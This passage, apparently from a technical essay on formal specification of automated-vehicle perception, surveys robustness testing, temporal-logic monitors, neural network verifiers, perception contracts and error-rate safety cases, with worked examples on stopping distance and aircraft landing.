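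One example concerns handwritten digits. Let x₁ be an image with the correct label v, let x₂ be a blurred copy, and let d₁ and d₂ be the model's answers. The postcondition is

d₂ = v → d₁ = v.

If the model classifies the blurred digit correctly, it must also classify the sharp one correctly. The equivalent requirement for a car would be that a detector that finds a pedestrian in fog also finds the same pedestrian in clear air.

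The Nomos tool turns a specification into a program that generates inputs and looks for violations. Christakis and colleagues wrote 30 properties for models that handled criminal records, credit applications, digits, spoken commands, hotel reviews and a moon-landing game. With 5,000 tests per property in each run, they found violations of 24 of the properties. Although the digit model was 97% accurate, an average run found about 22 distinct violations of the blurring rule.

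They also used violations in training, with the moon-landing game. They trained ten policies in the usual way and ten that sometimes started from game states where earlier tests had found violations. When they compared the policy with the fewest violations from each run, the modified training produced fewer violations in eight of ten pairs and never produced more. It also reached a higher maximum reward in nine. This small study of a simple game is only weak evidence about cameras, but it suggests that developers can use violations to improve a model as well as to find its faults. These were all tests, though, so properties that passed may still fail on inputs nobody tried.

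### Rules for a detector's reports over time

Constraints are easier to write over a detector's output than over its input, because the output is already a list of objects, each with a class such as "cyclist", a confidence and a box. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) motivates this approach with the 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car hit a pedestrian. Several sensors had detected her, but the perception system did not classify her consistently, so the car could not predict her path. Metrics that score each frame separately can miss such a failure.

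One requirement for a perception component is that a newly detected object must receive a class within one second and keep it until the object disappears. This specification is event-based, since the one-second limit runs from the object's first detection. Standard temporal logics have trouble expressing it because they work with a fixed set of signals. *PerceMon* (2021) explains that these logics don't allow for monitors that handle arbitrarily many objects per frame.

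Dokhanchi and colleagues designed timed quality temporal logic for this purpose in 2018. It can refer to "every object in this frame" and can store the moment at which it picked an object out. Leaving out the one-second allowance for unclassified objects, the requirement is

G ∀a@x. G ∀b. (b = a → C(b) = C(a)).

Here ∀ means "for every", C(a) is the class of a, and @x stores the current frame as x. The formula means that if an object a is reported in any frame x, and an object b reported in frame x or later is the same object, then b has the class that a had in frame x.

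Hekmatnejad and colleagues checked the full requirement on the output of a detector called SqueezeDet for six frames from KITTI, a collection of driving recordings. SqueezeDet labelled one object a cyclist in the first two frames and a pedestrian in the third, which violated the requirement. This violation can be detected without ground truth. A real change from cyclist to pedestrian, when someone gets off and pushes the bicycle, would also violate the requirement, but it could not happen in the 0.04 seconds between two frames.

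The formula assumes that the system tracks objects correctly. Some identities in this recording are wrong, and in general a violation could come from the tracker rather than the classifier. If the requirement is too strict, engineers can relax it, for example to a correct class in at least four frames out of five. Checking that version does need the ground truth or some substitute for it.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues' spatio-temporal perception logic adds reasoning about regions, so it can express rules such as that an object must not jump across the image between frames, or that every three-dimensional box must contain at least one laser scanner point. The laser-point rule works like a necessary condition, because it catches detections where there is no solid object. The team also found inconsistencies in KITTI's human labels when they used the logic to check them as if they were a detector's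 output.

Greater expressive power makes checking slower. Checking the full logic is PSPACE-hard, so the worst cases probably take exponential time, but the team identified a fragment that a monitor can check in polynomial time. The formulas still depend on the detector's own class names. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) instead applies temporal logic to learned embeddings of the images.

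### What network verifiers prove

Tests and monitors can find violations but can't show that there are none. Network verifiers can, for some properties of some networks. Most of the research concerns local robustness, which Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, write as

∀x′. ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε → f(x′) = f(x).

Here f is the network, x is a particular image and x′ is any image within distance ε of it. The distance ‖x − x′‖ might be the largest change in any one pixel. Alberti and colleagues argue that this property is popular because functional specifications for images are difficult to write.

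A verifier can't try every x′, so many verifiers calculate with ranges instead. A typical artificial neuron outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs. For example, two such neurons might output h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), and we might want to prove that h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 whenever x lies between −1 and 1. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the ranges gives only h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2.

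The claim is true, but this calculation is too crude to prove it. If we split the problem into x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, one of the neurons outputs 0 in each case and the bound becomes 1, which completes the proof. With n neurons there are up to 2ⁿ such cases, so a verifier may find a proof, find a counterexample, or run out of time.

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, eight teams took part in 2025, with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The organisers ran the tools on hardware of equal cost. Entrants received the networks in a common format called ONNX and the properties in one called VNN-LIB. A typical VNN-LIB property is

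lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i → cⱼ ≤ f(x)ⱼ ≤ dⱼ for every j.

One form of partial specification requires every output to lie in a given range whenever every input lies in its given range. It may also require one output to be lower than others. This form can express local robustness and the ACAS Xu properties, but not comparisons between two runs or the passing of one network's output to another.

The CAISAR platform has a richer language, which it translates into the input formats of nine verifiers. Its main technique is to move part of the specification into the network. To compare two networks, for instance, it builds one network that contains both and calculates the difference between their outputs, then uses a verifier to check a simple bound on the result.

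The same technique closes what Alberti and colleagues call the embedding gap. One ACAS Xu property applies when the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and much slower, and limits the score for "clear of conflict" to 1,500. But the network takes rescaled inputs, so the verifier's input file contains different numbers. If the rescaling is wrong, the verifier can give a valid proof of the wrong statement. CAISAR lets engineers write the property in the original units and adds the rescaling to the network.

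This made verification harder. The verifier PyRAT proved six of ten ACAS Xu properties in their usual form but only two in the original units, and timed out on the rest. The Python interface to another verifier, Marabou, reported counterexamples to three properties that do hold, so running more than one tool is worthwhile. For a property of two networks in sequence, two of the three verifiers that Alberti and colleagues tried gave no answer within an hour. Every verifier timed out when asked to bound the difference between two networks.

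These results make it hard to give a single figure for the size of network that verifiers can handle. Alberti and colleagues report that the tools cope with increasingly large networks, but the difficulty also depends on the property and the permitted inputs. The ACAS Xu networks have only 300 hidden neurons and five inputs each, yet adding the rescaling alone left PyRAT unable to prove four properties it had previously proved. A one-megapixel greyscale camera supplies a million inputs. Robustness proofs for image networks are feasible because each covers only a small neighbourhood of one image, so they show much less than a proof about all images would.

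The competition's properties also do not concern the behaviour of a vehicle. Sasaki (2026), reporting on a companion competition, describes them as open-loop, meaning that they cover only the network, not the system it controls.

### A detector that always answers "no pedestrian"

A detector that answers "no" to every image would be useless in a car, but it would satisfy most of the constraints described so far. It is locally robust around every image, for every ε, and satisfies every invariant, because its answer never changes. It satisfies every necessary condition, since these only restrict what may get a "yes". It never reports an object, so no reported object can change class, jump across the image or lack laser points. A model that gave the same answer to every input would satisfy 28 of the 30 Nomos properties, all but the two about the moon-landing game.

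A detector that never reports a pedestrian satisfies the other constraints, but it violates the sufficient condition, Ped1 → F(I) = yes, if even one image satisfies Ped1. As with the flight computer that never issues a command, prohibitions and consistency rules can't replace a requirement to act. A partial specification for a safety-critical detector therefore needs at least one constraint that requires the detector to report a pedestrian. Such constraints are the hardest to write over pixels, because writing them means identifying some images that definitely show a pedestrian.

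No developer would deploy a detector that always answers "no", but a milder version of the problem occurs in practice. No test violated six of the Nomos properties, but Christakis and colleagues found that four of these held trivially, because the feature in question almost never affected the models' answers. A developer who saw only the list of passed properties might conclude that the models used these features correctly.

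Robustness also differs from accuracy in detectors that do respond to their input. The formula for local robustness requires f(x′) = f(x), whether or not f(x) is right. If the detector misses a pedestrian in x, a proof of robustness shows that it misses the pedestrian in every nearby image as well. We can strengthen the property by choosing a labelled image and requiring the correct answer throughout its neighbourhood:

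‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε → f(x′) = label(x).

The detector that always answers "no" fails this specification as soon as one of the labelled images shows a pedestrian. A proof also covers far more images than a test on x alone. If each of a million pixels may go up or down by one brightness level, the neighbourhood contains up to 3^1,000,000 images, a number with about 477,000 digits. But these images all look practically identical to a person, so the proof covers hardly any new situations. Even the next frame of the same video, in which the pedestrian has moved slightly, will usually lie outside the neighbourhood, because pixels at the edge of a dark coat change by far more than one level.

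### Performance and robustness together

One response is to require both accuracy and robustness. Gauerhof (2023), in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*, does this for a pedestrian detector at crossings, with performance and robustness as the detector's essential properties. The detector's data has four essential properties of its own. Roughly, accurateness means that the labels are right, balance that no kind of case is overrepresented, relevance that the images come from the conditions the car will meet, and completeness that they include all the variations that matter.

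Gauerhof starts with a safety goal for the vehicle, uses the operational design domain to limit the conditions the vehicle must handle, and refines the goal into requirements for the detector and its data. One requirement limits the detector's miss rate, which would rule out a detector that always answers "no". Most of these requirements are not formal constraints of Salay and Czarnecki's kind, and the evidence that they are met comes from testing rather than proof. Gauerhof also warns against using benchmark rankings as evidence of safety. The best available detector may not be good enough, and one with a lower average score may be safe if it meets the safety requirements.

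The experiments used a fairly small neural network trained on JAAD, a set of 346 driving clips with about 82,000 images. Gauerhof looked for missed and phantom detections that recurred through a video sequence, since an error that persists from frame to frame is more likely to have a systematic cause. The errors fell into ten categories, and Gauerhof proposed adding training images that represent them. Because the categories came from observed errors, nobody had to define a pedestrian in advance, but the list covers only the failures that this network showed on this data.

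Gauerhof and colleagues developed FACER, a monitor for unfamiliar inputs. It is a small network that classifies the detector's internal activity as normal or anomalous. In tests with eight types of noise on standard image collections, a FACER trained on mild noise also recognised severe noise, and one trained on several types recognised others that were not in its training data. It also helped with the pedestrian detector, both on JAAD images with rectangles blanked out and on street scenes from a different data set. We can think of FACER as a learned substitute for a precondition that nobody knows how to write down, namely that the image resembles those the detector was trained on. But FACER is itself learned, so it also lacks a complete specification.

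### How much the objection leaves standing

Defenders of partial specifications can grant that robustness is not accuracy. Salay and Czarnecki never proposed replacing data requirements or testing with constraints, and a constraint can be useful even if it is not enough for safety and the specification is incomplete. A proof that the detector never reports a pedestrian taller than 8 feet would rule out one class of phantoms for every image, including images nobody collected. A check on class changes would have flagged the error in the KITTI recording as it happened, when no ground truth was available.

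I think this reply succeeds, but it works better for phantom detections and inconsistent reports than for missed detections. A monitor can catch a detector that flickers between "cyclist" and "pedestrian" because its reports are inconsistent, but a detector that steadily overlooks a person produces no such inconsistency. To catch that error, the monitor needs a constraint that requires a report and independent evidence that the constraint applies, such as a solid object that a laser scanner has found in the car's path.

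Engineers also have a reason to keep constraints on the component even if they can derive other requirements from the vehicle's safety goals. Gauerhof points out that an analysis of the vehicle would not reveal the need for robustness to particular kinds of noise, because that need depends on how the developers built the network. Two detectors with the same task in the same car may fail on different images, and engineers cannot tell which images from the safety goal alone.

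## The case for deriving perception requirements from system safety

Engineers can state a car's required and forbidden behaviour without mentioning images. "The car never hits a pedestrian" and "the car never brakes hard on a clear road" concern positions, speeds and distances, for which good physical models exist. Seshia proposes formalising requirements of this kind and calculating from them what the perception component must deliver. The resulting requirement depends on the car's brakes and controller, but not on how the detector was built.

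### From stopping distance to a detection requirement

Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and a pedestrian is standing in its path. The brakes take hold 0.5 seconds after the detector reports the pedestrian, and the car then slows down at 6 m/s². It covers 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 m during the delay and 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 m while braking, or 26.25 m in total. The detector must therefore report the pedestrian before the distance falls to 26.25 m. At speed v, the distance is

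d_stop(v) = 0.5v + v²/12.

At 30 m/s it is 90 m, so doubling the speed more than triples the range at which the detector has to work.

The derivation turns the safety goal, which was a prohibition, into a required behaviour with a deadline, like braking the train in time. A detector that always outputs "no pedestrian" violates this requirement, even though it satisfies every robustness and invariance property. The requirement doesn't help a pedestrian who steps out 10 m ahead of the car, because no detector could prevent that collision at this speed. Engineers have to handle such cases elsewhere in the system, for example by making the car drive more slowly past parked vehicles.

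Many detectors also estimate the distance, and we can calculate how wrong the estimate may be. Write d for the true distance and d̂ for the estimate, and treat a missed pedestrian as an infinite estimate. Suppose the controller brakes whenever d̂ is 30 m or less. Then avoiding a collision requires

d ≤ 26.25 → d̂ ≤ 30.

An overestimate of 3 m is harmless at the critical distance, but an overestimate of 5 m is not. The formula sets no lower limit on the estimate. A detector that always reports a pedestrian one metre ahead satisfies it, because the car never moves. To rule that out, engineers need a second requirement on the vehicle, such as that it must not brake when the nearest pedestrian is more than 40 m away. This gives

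d > 40 → d̂ > 30.

When the true distance is between 26.25 and 40 m, any estimate is acceptable. Outside that range, an estimate can be badly wrong without breaking either rule, such as 35 m when the true distance is 60 m. The numbers depend on details of the design. For instance, if the detector produces only ten estimates a second, the car can travel 1.5 m between them, so the 26.25 m limit has to rise to 27.75 m.

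### Weakest preconditions

This calculation uses a standard technique from program analysis, finding the weakest precondition. The weakest precondition of a program is the least demanding condition on its starting state that guarantees a wanted result. If a program adds 1 to x and we want x ≤ 10 afterwards, the weakest precondition is x ≤ 9. Requiring x ≤ 5 would also work but is stricter than necessary.

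Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, apply the idea to the controller of a vehicle with automated emergency braking. Let S be the set of safe states. The weakest precondition wp(controller)(S) is then the set of perception outputs from which the controller keeps the vehicle in S, and perception must satisfy

∀x ∈ S: perception(x) ∈ wp(controller)(S).

If it does, one pass through the loop of sensing, deciding and acting takes the system from one safe state to another. The same argument applies to every later pass in the journey.

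S must contain only states from which the car can still stop in time. The set of all states in which the car has not yet hit anyone is too large, because it includes states where no controller can prevent a collision, such as when the car is travelling at 15 m/s and is 2 m from a pedestrian.

The formula as written also has the same set of acceptable outputs for every x, whereas an estimate of 35 m is fine when the pedestrian is 60 m away and dangerous when the pedestrian is 20 m away. To allow for this, let g(y) be the controller's command when it receives the estimate y, and let f(x, u) be the state that follows x under command u. The acceptable estimates in state x are then

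W(x) = {y : f(x, g(y)) ∈ S}.

With such a specification, one team can work on perception and another on control. If the control team changes the controller, the evidence about perception remains valid as long as the new controller correctly handles every estimate that the old one did, that is, wp(old) ⊆ wp(new). (Rueß and Burton print this inclusion in reverse, which would allow a new controller to fail on estimates that were previously safe.) Changing the braking threshold can violate this condition. If the team lowers it from 30 m to 28 m, an estimate of 29 m at a true distance of 26 m becomes dangerous. If the team raises it to 32 m, an estimate of 31 m at a true distance of 45 m causes needless braking.

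Rueß and Burton present this as an initial idea that still needs testing on demanding real systems. Computing the precondition for a realistic controller also requires suitable simplifications of the controller and its surroundings.

### Perception contracts

With a perception contract, engineers can prove one part of the idea and test the other. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines the contract as a map M that assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates. The contract must meet two conditions for a stated range of states and environments, where an environment e is a combination of factors such as light and weather.

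- Conformance: for every state x and environment e in the range, the estimate that perception actually produces lies in M(x).
- Correctness: if we replace perception with M, so that the controller may receive any estimate in M(x), the system still satisfies its safety requirement R.

Conformance and correctness together imply that the real system satisfies R. Suppose the real system is in a state x that the system with M could also reach. By conformance, the real estimate lies in M(x), so the next real state is also one that the system with M could reach. Both systems start from the same states, so by induction the system with M could reach every state that the real system reaches. By correctness, all of those states satisfy R.

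Conformance has to hold at every state the real system reaches, and nobody knows which states those are before the proof. This appears circular, but Li and colleagues point out that a very crude outer limit on those states is enough to start with.

A larger M(x) makes conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder to prove. If M(x) contains every possible estimate, any detector conforms, but correctness fails because the controller may receive disastrous estimates. Correctness is easy to prove for a good controller when M(x) contains only the true value, but no real detector conforms. A useful contract therefore has to permit the errors that perception makes while excluding those that cause accidents.

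The simplest contract sets a fixed error limit, such as requiring every estimate to be within 2 m of the truth. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, report that fixed limits work in fairly stationary surroundings but become too restrictive as conditions vary more. A contract can instead allow larger errors in states where they are harmless.

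*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) also models perception by its errors instead of its mapping from images to outputs. It derives a condition under which the vehicle remains stable, with stability defined in terms of average squared deviations. This is weaker than proving that the vehicle never leaves a safe region, because the average can be small even when a rare deviation is large.

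### Learning and refining a contract

Li and colleagues learn contracts from examples of a detector's behaviour. Their LearnContract algorithm draws random states and environments, runs the perception code on each, and records the estimates. It fits a function M_c(x) that gives the typical estimate for each state, then a radius M_r(x) around it that is large enough to include a chosen share of the recorded estimates, such as 91%. This share is slightly higher than the conformance the engineers want, to allow for sampling error. M(x) consists of all estimates within M_r(x) of M_c(x). The typical estimate can differ from the true value, so if a detector consistently reads 5 m too far, the contract includes that bias.

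A contract learned in this way describes the detector but may not be safe. In thick fog the estimates may scatter so widely that M(x) includes some that would crash the aircraft. A second algorithm, DaRePC, therefore refines the contract using the safety requirement:

1. Learn a contract for the full range of environments.
2. Replace perception with the contract and compute, for each moment, a set that contains every state the system could be in.
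3. If these sets always lie inside R, the contract is correct for the starting states in question.
4. If at some moment the set lies entirely outside R, return those starting states and environments as a counterexample.
5. If the set lies partly outside R, split the starting states into smaller groups, drop the environments in which the estimates were furthest from the truth, learn a new contract and try again.

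Li and colleagues proved that, under several assumptions, the algorithm eventually returns either a correct contract or a counterexample. Perception must conform to the learned contracts, and the contracts must approach the detector's actual behaviour as the range of environments shrinks towards one nominal environment. The system must also satisfy or violate the requirement by some margin.

The algorithm returns a range of environments along with the contract. Mitra and colleagues describe this as a way to discover a safe operational design domain. Engineers usually have to propose the domain themselves and then look for evidence that the system is safe within it.

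### Landing an aircraft and racing a drone

Li and colleagues first applied the method to a prototype that lands an aircraft by camera. A neural network finds key points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation turns them into an estimate of the aircraft's position and direction. The planned approach starts 2.3 km from touchdown at a height of 120 m and descends at 3 degrees. The requirement is that the aircraft stay inside a series of boxes that get smaller towards the runway. If it leaves them, it has to break off the landing. The team ran the actual perception code with a simulated aircraft and simulated images, and varied the ambient light and the sun's angle.

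The other system flies a drone through a series of gates in a laboratory. The drone has to stay inside a pipe-shaped region that passes through the gates. Its perception software makes many guesses about the drone's position and keeps those that best match the camera image. The team built a photorealistic simulator of the room and varied the light and fog. Perception was so sensitive to these conditions that the team set a much lower target for conformance.

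| | Landing | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Target conformance | 90% | 70% |
| Conformance of the final contract on sampled data | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance during separate simulated flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Flights in the accepted conditions that met the requirement | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Flights in the excluded conditions that broke it | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

After 12 rounds of refinement, DaRePC proved the landing system correct under the conditions it accepted, for aircraft that start in a zone 10 m long, 10 m wide and 4 m high. Those conditions excluded much of the dimmest and brightest ambient light, as well as a region where the ambient light was nearly normal but glare from the sun hid the key points on the runway. At the same sun angles, the system worked reliably in much dimmer ambient light because sunlight made up for the dimness. An engineer who tested one factor at a time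 could easily miss this interaction between ambient light and sun angle.

With a larger starting zone, 30 m long and 40 m high, DaRePC found a counterexample instead. All 30 simulated flights from the states and conditions it returned violated the requirement.

For the drone, the accepted conditions formed a roughly ball-shaped region around clear air and full light. The contract is harder to interpret here because the perception software also uses earlier images, so the same position and weather can produce different estimates. To handle this, the team sampled along the planned path, so the conformance figure applies to flights that stay near it.

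Li and colleagues proved that the systems are safe if every estimate lies in M(x), but in both studies some estimates did not. About one sampled estimate in 13 fell outside the contract in the landing study, and more than one in four did in the drone study. In the 30 simulated landings, an average of about 14 estimates per flight fell outside the contract, yet every flight met the requirement. One flight left the computed set of reachable states but stayed within the safe boxes. Violations of the contract are therefore often harmless, but the proof does not show which ones are.

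### The weakest assumption about perception

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) compute what any detector would have to do to keep the system safe, without looking at the network or its data, whereas a learned contract starts from what a particular detector does. Their example is TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that helps an aeroplane follow the centre line of a taxiway. From a camera image, it estimates the aeroplane's distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. The aeroplane must stay within 8 m of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

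The team modelled the controller and the aeroplane's motion as a machine with finitely many states. In the coarsest version there are three positions (left, centre and right) and three headings (left, straight and right), so perception can give nine different estimates. Call this machine M₁. The weakest assumption A is the one for which, whatever perception component N we connect to M₁,

M₁ ∥ N satisfies the safety property if and only if N satisfies A.

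The symbol ∥ means that the two run together. Because of the "if and only if", A excludes every unsafe detector and no safe one. Any correct contract for the same model is therefore at least as strict as A.

The team first checked that M₁ is safe with perfect perception, so that any remaining problem must come from wrong estimates. The algorithm then allows perception to report anything and finds the sequences of events that end in an error. It works backwards from each error to the last estimate that could have prevented it, and forbids the estimates that lead to the error. The permitted sequences make up the assumption.

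The team also extracted simpler rules that apply to one image at a time. For example, suppose the aeroplane is on the right of the taxiway and heading further right. Only a left turn can keep it on the taxiway. The controller turns left for three of the nine estimates: "right, heading right", "right, heading straight" and "centre, heading right". The rule accepts only these three. An ordinary accuracy test would count two of them as errors. When the aeroplane is in the centre and heading straight, all nine estimates are acceptable, because no single command can take it off the taxiway and the next estimate gives it a chance to recover.

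These rules relate the true state to the estimate, so they are effectively perception contracts. If perception satisfies all of them, it also satisfies the weakest assumption. The project's industrial partner was using them to help work out requirements for the network.

The size of the model limits the method, but a laptop handled a model of the controller and aeroplane with 303 possible estimates and 92,709 states. It computed the assumption, which had only 301 states, in about 82 seconds. The result is exact only for the model. A real aeroplane doesn't move between three positions in single steps, and a finer grid reduces this mismatch but doesn't remove it.

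Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed a version of the assumption that depends only on the estimates, so that a monitor can check it while the aeroplane is taxiing. The monitor has no access to the true position, but the sequence of estimates determines that position because the aeroplane in the model starts in a known place and responds to each command in exactly one way. On a real taxiway, a crosswind would make the position impossible to determine this way. The monitor is also restrictive. In a probabilistic model of the same system, the chance that it would abort the run at some point approached 1 as the run got longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

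### Dividing a system contract by the controller's

Another way to find the missing requirement is to calculate directly with contracts. A contract is a pair (A, G) of assumptions and guarantees, much like a routine's precondition and postcondition. *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) compares a contract to a component's datasheet.

Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, present a tool that computes with such contracts. One of its operations is the quotient. Given a contract C for the whole system and a contract C′ for the part that already exists, C/C′ is the contract for the missing part. Its defining property, which *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) restates, is that for any contract X,

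C′ ∥ X ≤ C if and only if X ≤ C/C′.

Here ≤ means "is at least as strict as", so the quotient is the least demanding contract that completes the system. The weakest assumption plays the same role for a finite-state machine.

In an example from Incer and colleagues, the system must turn an input i of at most 1 into an output of at most 2i + 1. The existing part turns i into a signal s of at most 2i. The quotient is a component that, whenever s is at most 2, produces an output of at most s + 1. Since s + 1 is at most 2i + 1, the two parts together meet the system's contract.

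The team applied this to a car that approaches a crosswalk, where there may be a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. The system contract covers distances d from 1 to 10. It requires the car to satisfy its rule about pedestrians with a probability of at least 0.99(1 − 0.1d). Let TP be the true positive rate, the share of pedestrians that the detector recognises. By modelling the car with different detection rates, the team found that the controller satisfies the rule with a probability of at least 1.58·TP − 0.622, provided that TP is at least 0.6. Perception therefore has to satisfy

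1.58·TP − 0.622 ≥ 0.99(1 − 0.1d),

which gives TP ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d. The detector must recognise about 96% of pedestrians at distance 1 and about 71% at distance 5. Beyond about 6.7, the controller's own minimum of 60% takes over.

The numbers illustrate the method and would not make an acceptable safety goal. At distance 5 the system contract lets the car break its rule about half the time, and at distance 10 it requires nothing. If we require a probability of 0.99 at every distance, the same division gives TP ≥ 1.02, which no detector can achieve. Even with perfect detection, the controller's contract guarantees only 0.958. This is useful to know before working on the detector, because meeting the goal requires either a better controller or a better analysis of the existing one.

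Pacti handles only contracts made of linear inequalities, so the team had to approximate the controller's behaviour with straight lines, which are valid only over the range of detection rates the team sampled.

### Correcting perception at run time

A contract M gives the permitted estimates for each true state, but a car on the road has only the estimate. To use a contract while driving, we have to read it backwards. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, work with

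M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)},

the set of true states that could have produced the estimate y. They assume the worst state in that set and let the controller respond to it.

In the stopping example, suppose a contract guarantees that estimates are within 3 m of the truth. If the detector reports 32 m, the true distance lies between 29 and 35 m. A controller that uses the estimate directly doesn't brake, because its threshold is 30 m. The corrected system uses the lower bound of 29 m and brakes. This correction needs a contract that describes the detector closely. The two rules derived from the vehicle's requirements permit an estimate of 35 m at every true distance above 26.25 m, so a system that inverted them would brake almost all the time.

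"Worst" needs a precise meaning. Miao and colleagues require a risk score such that any command that keeps a riskier state safe also keeps a less risky state safe. Following distance fits this requirement naturally, since braking that saves a car 10 m behind another also saves one 20 m behind. Lane position is harder, because a sharp right turn may save a car at the left edge of its lane but would send one at the right edge off the road. The team used a score based on closeness to the unsafe states and chose its weights by trial. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) needs no score because it allows an action only if it is safe for every state in the predicted set.

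Miao and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator, on a car that follows another car and keeps to its lane. They learned M⁻¹ directly from driving data using a Bayesian neural network, which gives a spread of possible states for each estimate. They combined three road shapes, three controllers and six kinds of weather into 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car completed all of them safely. With the learned detectors, it completed only 9, all in clear weather. In the other 45, for which the team had deliberately chosen extreme weather, it left its lane or hit the car in front.

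With the correction, the car completed 33 of the 45 scenarios it had previously failed and still completed the other 9. The 33 recovered runs took 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception, so the car didn't become safe simply by crawling or stopping. In the logs of the 12 remaining failures, the true state had fallen outside the inferred set, which is a conformance failure. On test data, the true state lay inside the set 91.2% of the time.

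Nine of the failures occurred with one steering controller, three with another and none with the third, although all three used the same detectors on the same roads. The comparison is imperfect because the cars took different paths, so their detectors received different images. But the results fit the central claim of this approach, that how good perception has to be depends on the system around it.

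### Why engineers can only test conformance

The main objection to perception contracts is that nobody can prove the half that concerns the neural network. Network verifiers work on a network's inputs and outputs, but a perception contract starts from the true state, which is not an input to the network. Stating the contract over pixels would require the set of all images the camera could take from a given position in every permitted light. Mitra and colleagues accept that perception contracts "are not input-output contracts for DNNs" (deep neural networks) and that network verifiers therefore can't prove them. Li and colleagues add that their landing and drone software is well beyond what such tools can handle in any case.

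Some researchers try to close the gap by modelling the camera. Mitra and colleagues describe a system that represents a camera's view of a runway as a neural network and attaches it to the front of the network under test. The combined network takes the aircraft's position as input, so a verifier can relate position to output. Another method builds the scene from triangles and computes exactly what a simple camera would see, but it took about an hour for scenes with up to 800 triangle edges. Others train a network to generate plausible images for each position. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces perception with a learned surrogate that takes the vehicle's state and some extra variables as inputs, then computes bounds on all the observations the surrogate can produce and all the states that can follow.

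These are real proofs about a network's outputs, so verifiers do have a role in this approach. But the proofs apply to the modelled camera or the learned surrogate. Whether the real camera produces only images that the model covers is another conformance question that engineers can answer only by testing.

So the objection is correct, and the guarantee for the whole system is conditional. The proof is still valuable because it covers every sequence of permitted errors from every starting state in the range. An error of 2 m to the left may be harmless once but fatal if repeated ten times in a row on a bend, and thirty simulated flights are unlikely to include the worst sequence.

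The proof also makes testing simpler, because engineers can check a detector against its contract instead of running the whole vehicle to find out whether the detector is good enough. They take images with known true states, run the detector on each and check whether the estimate lies in M(x). When they retrain the detector, they repeat these checks but don't need a new proof if the new detector conforms to the old contract.

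Finally, a contract forces engineers to state what they assume about perception, which they often leave out. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) examined 104 papers on control, verification and run-time assurance and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. Safety was the most common guarantee, but the papers often underspecified their assumptions about sensing and perception and rarely stated those about neural networks explicitly. The cancelled-route proof for the New York metro assumed that the driver sees the red signal, much as a proof based on a contract assumes that the detector conforms to it. The difference is that engineers can measure how often a detector breaks its contract, at least in the conditions they can test.

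## The case for error-rate targets and safety cases

A trained component will sometimes be wrong, even in the conditions it was trained for, but as Li and colleagues' simulated landings showed, many of its errors do no harm. Supporters of error-rate targets conclude that engineers should stop asking for a detector that never misses a pedestrian and should limit how often it makes dangerous errors. The required behaviour G(in_path → F[0,T] report) then becomes

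P(no report within T | a pedestrian enters the path) ≤ p,

and the prohibition on phantom detections becomes a limit on false reports per hour. Engineers set a similar limit on crashes for the whole vehicle, and argue in a safety case that the component's limits are strict enough to meet it.

Safety cases often don't show how a perception component's error rate affects the vehicle's crash rate. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) describes a published safety-case template with two sample claims, that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template doesn't show how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

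### Hazardous patterns of misperception

Salay and colleagues connect the two levels with conditional probabilities. They want every inner step of the argument to be deductive, so that generalising from test results, which is always uncertain, happens only at the bottom, where the evidence is introduced.

They call any frame in which the component's output differs from the ground truth a misperception. Most misperceptions are harmless, so the analysis looks for hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern pairs a driving scenario, in which some wrong action by the car would cause a crash, with the sequences of misperceptions that would lead to that action. For example, a car is waiting to turn left, and its detector misses an oncoming vehicle for long enough that the car starts to turn. The probability of a crash from one pattern is

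P(crash | scenario, misperceptions) × P(misperceptions | scenario) × P(scenario).

Normally only the middle factor depends on the detector. The first depends on how the car and other drivers behave after the error, and the last depends on the roads. If the patterns don't overlap, engineers can add up their probabilities and divide the vehicle's limit among them. They have to reserve part of the limit for crashes that fit no listed pattern. Salay and colleagues suggest basing this part on an American list of pre-crash scenarios that accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. They assume that crashes by human drivers are a guide to crashes by automated ones.

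The middle factor splits further, by conditions such as rain, lighting or crowding that affect perception without changing how the car drives:

P(misperceptions | scenario) = Σⱼ P(misperceptions | scenario, condition j) · P(condition j | scenario).

The paper works through one pattern, in which a car approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h and its laser-scanner detector loses sight of it. Physics and simulation showed that the shortest dangerous interruption in braking lasts 0.48 seconds, or five frames at ten frames a second. The software that tracks objects between frames drops a car only after nine missed frames in a row. The detector therefore has to miss at least 14 frames, out of at most 55 during the approach. If each miss is independent and has probability p, the chance of this is

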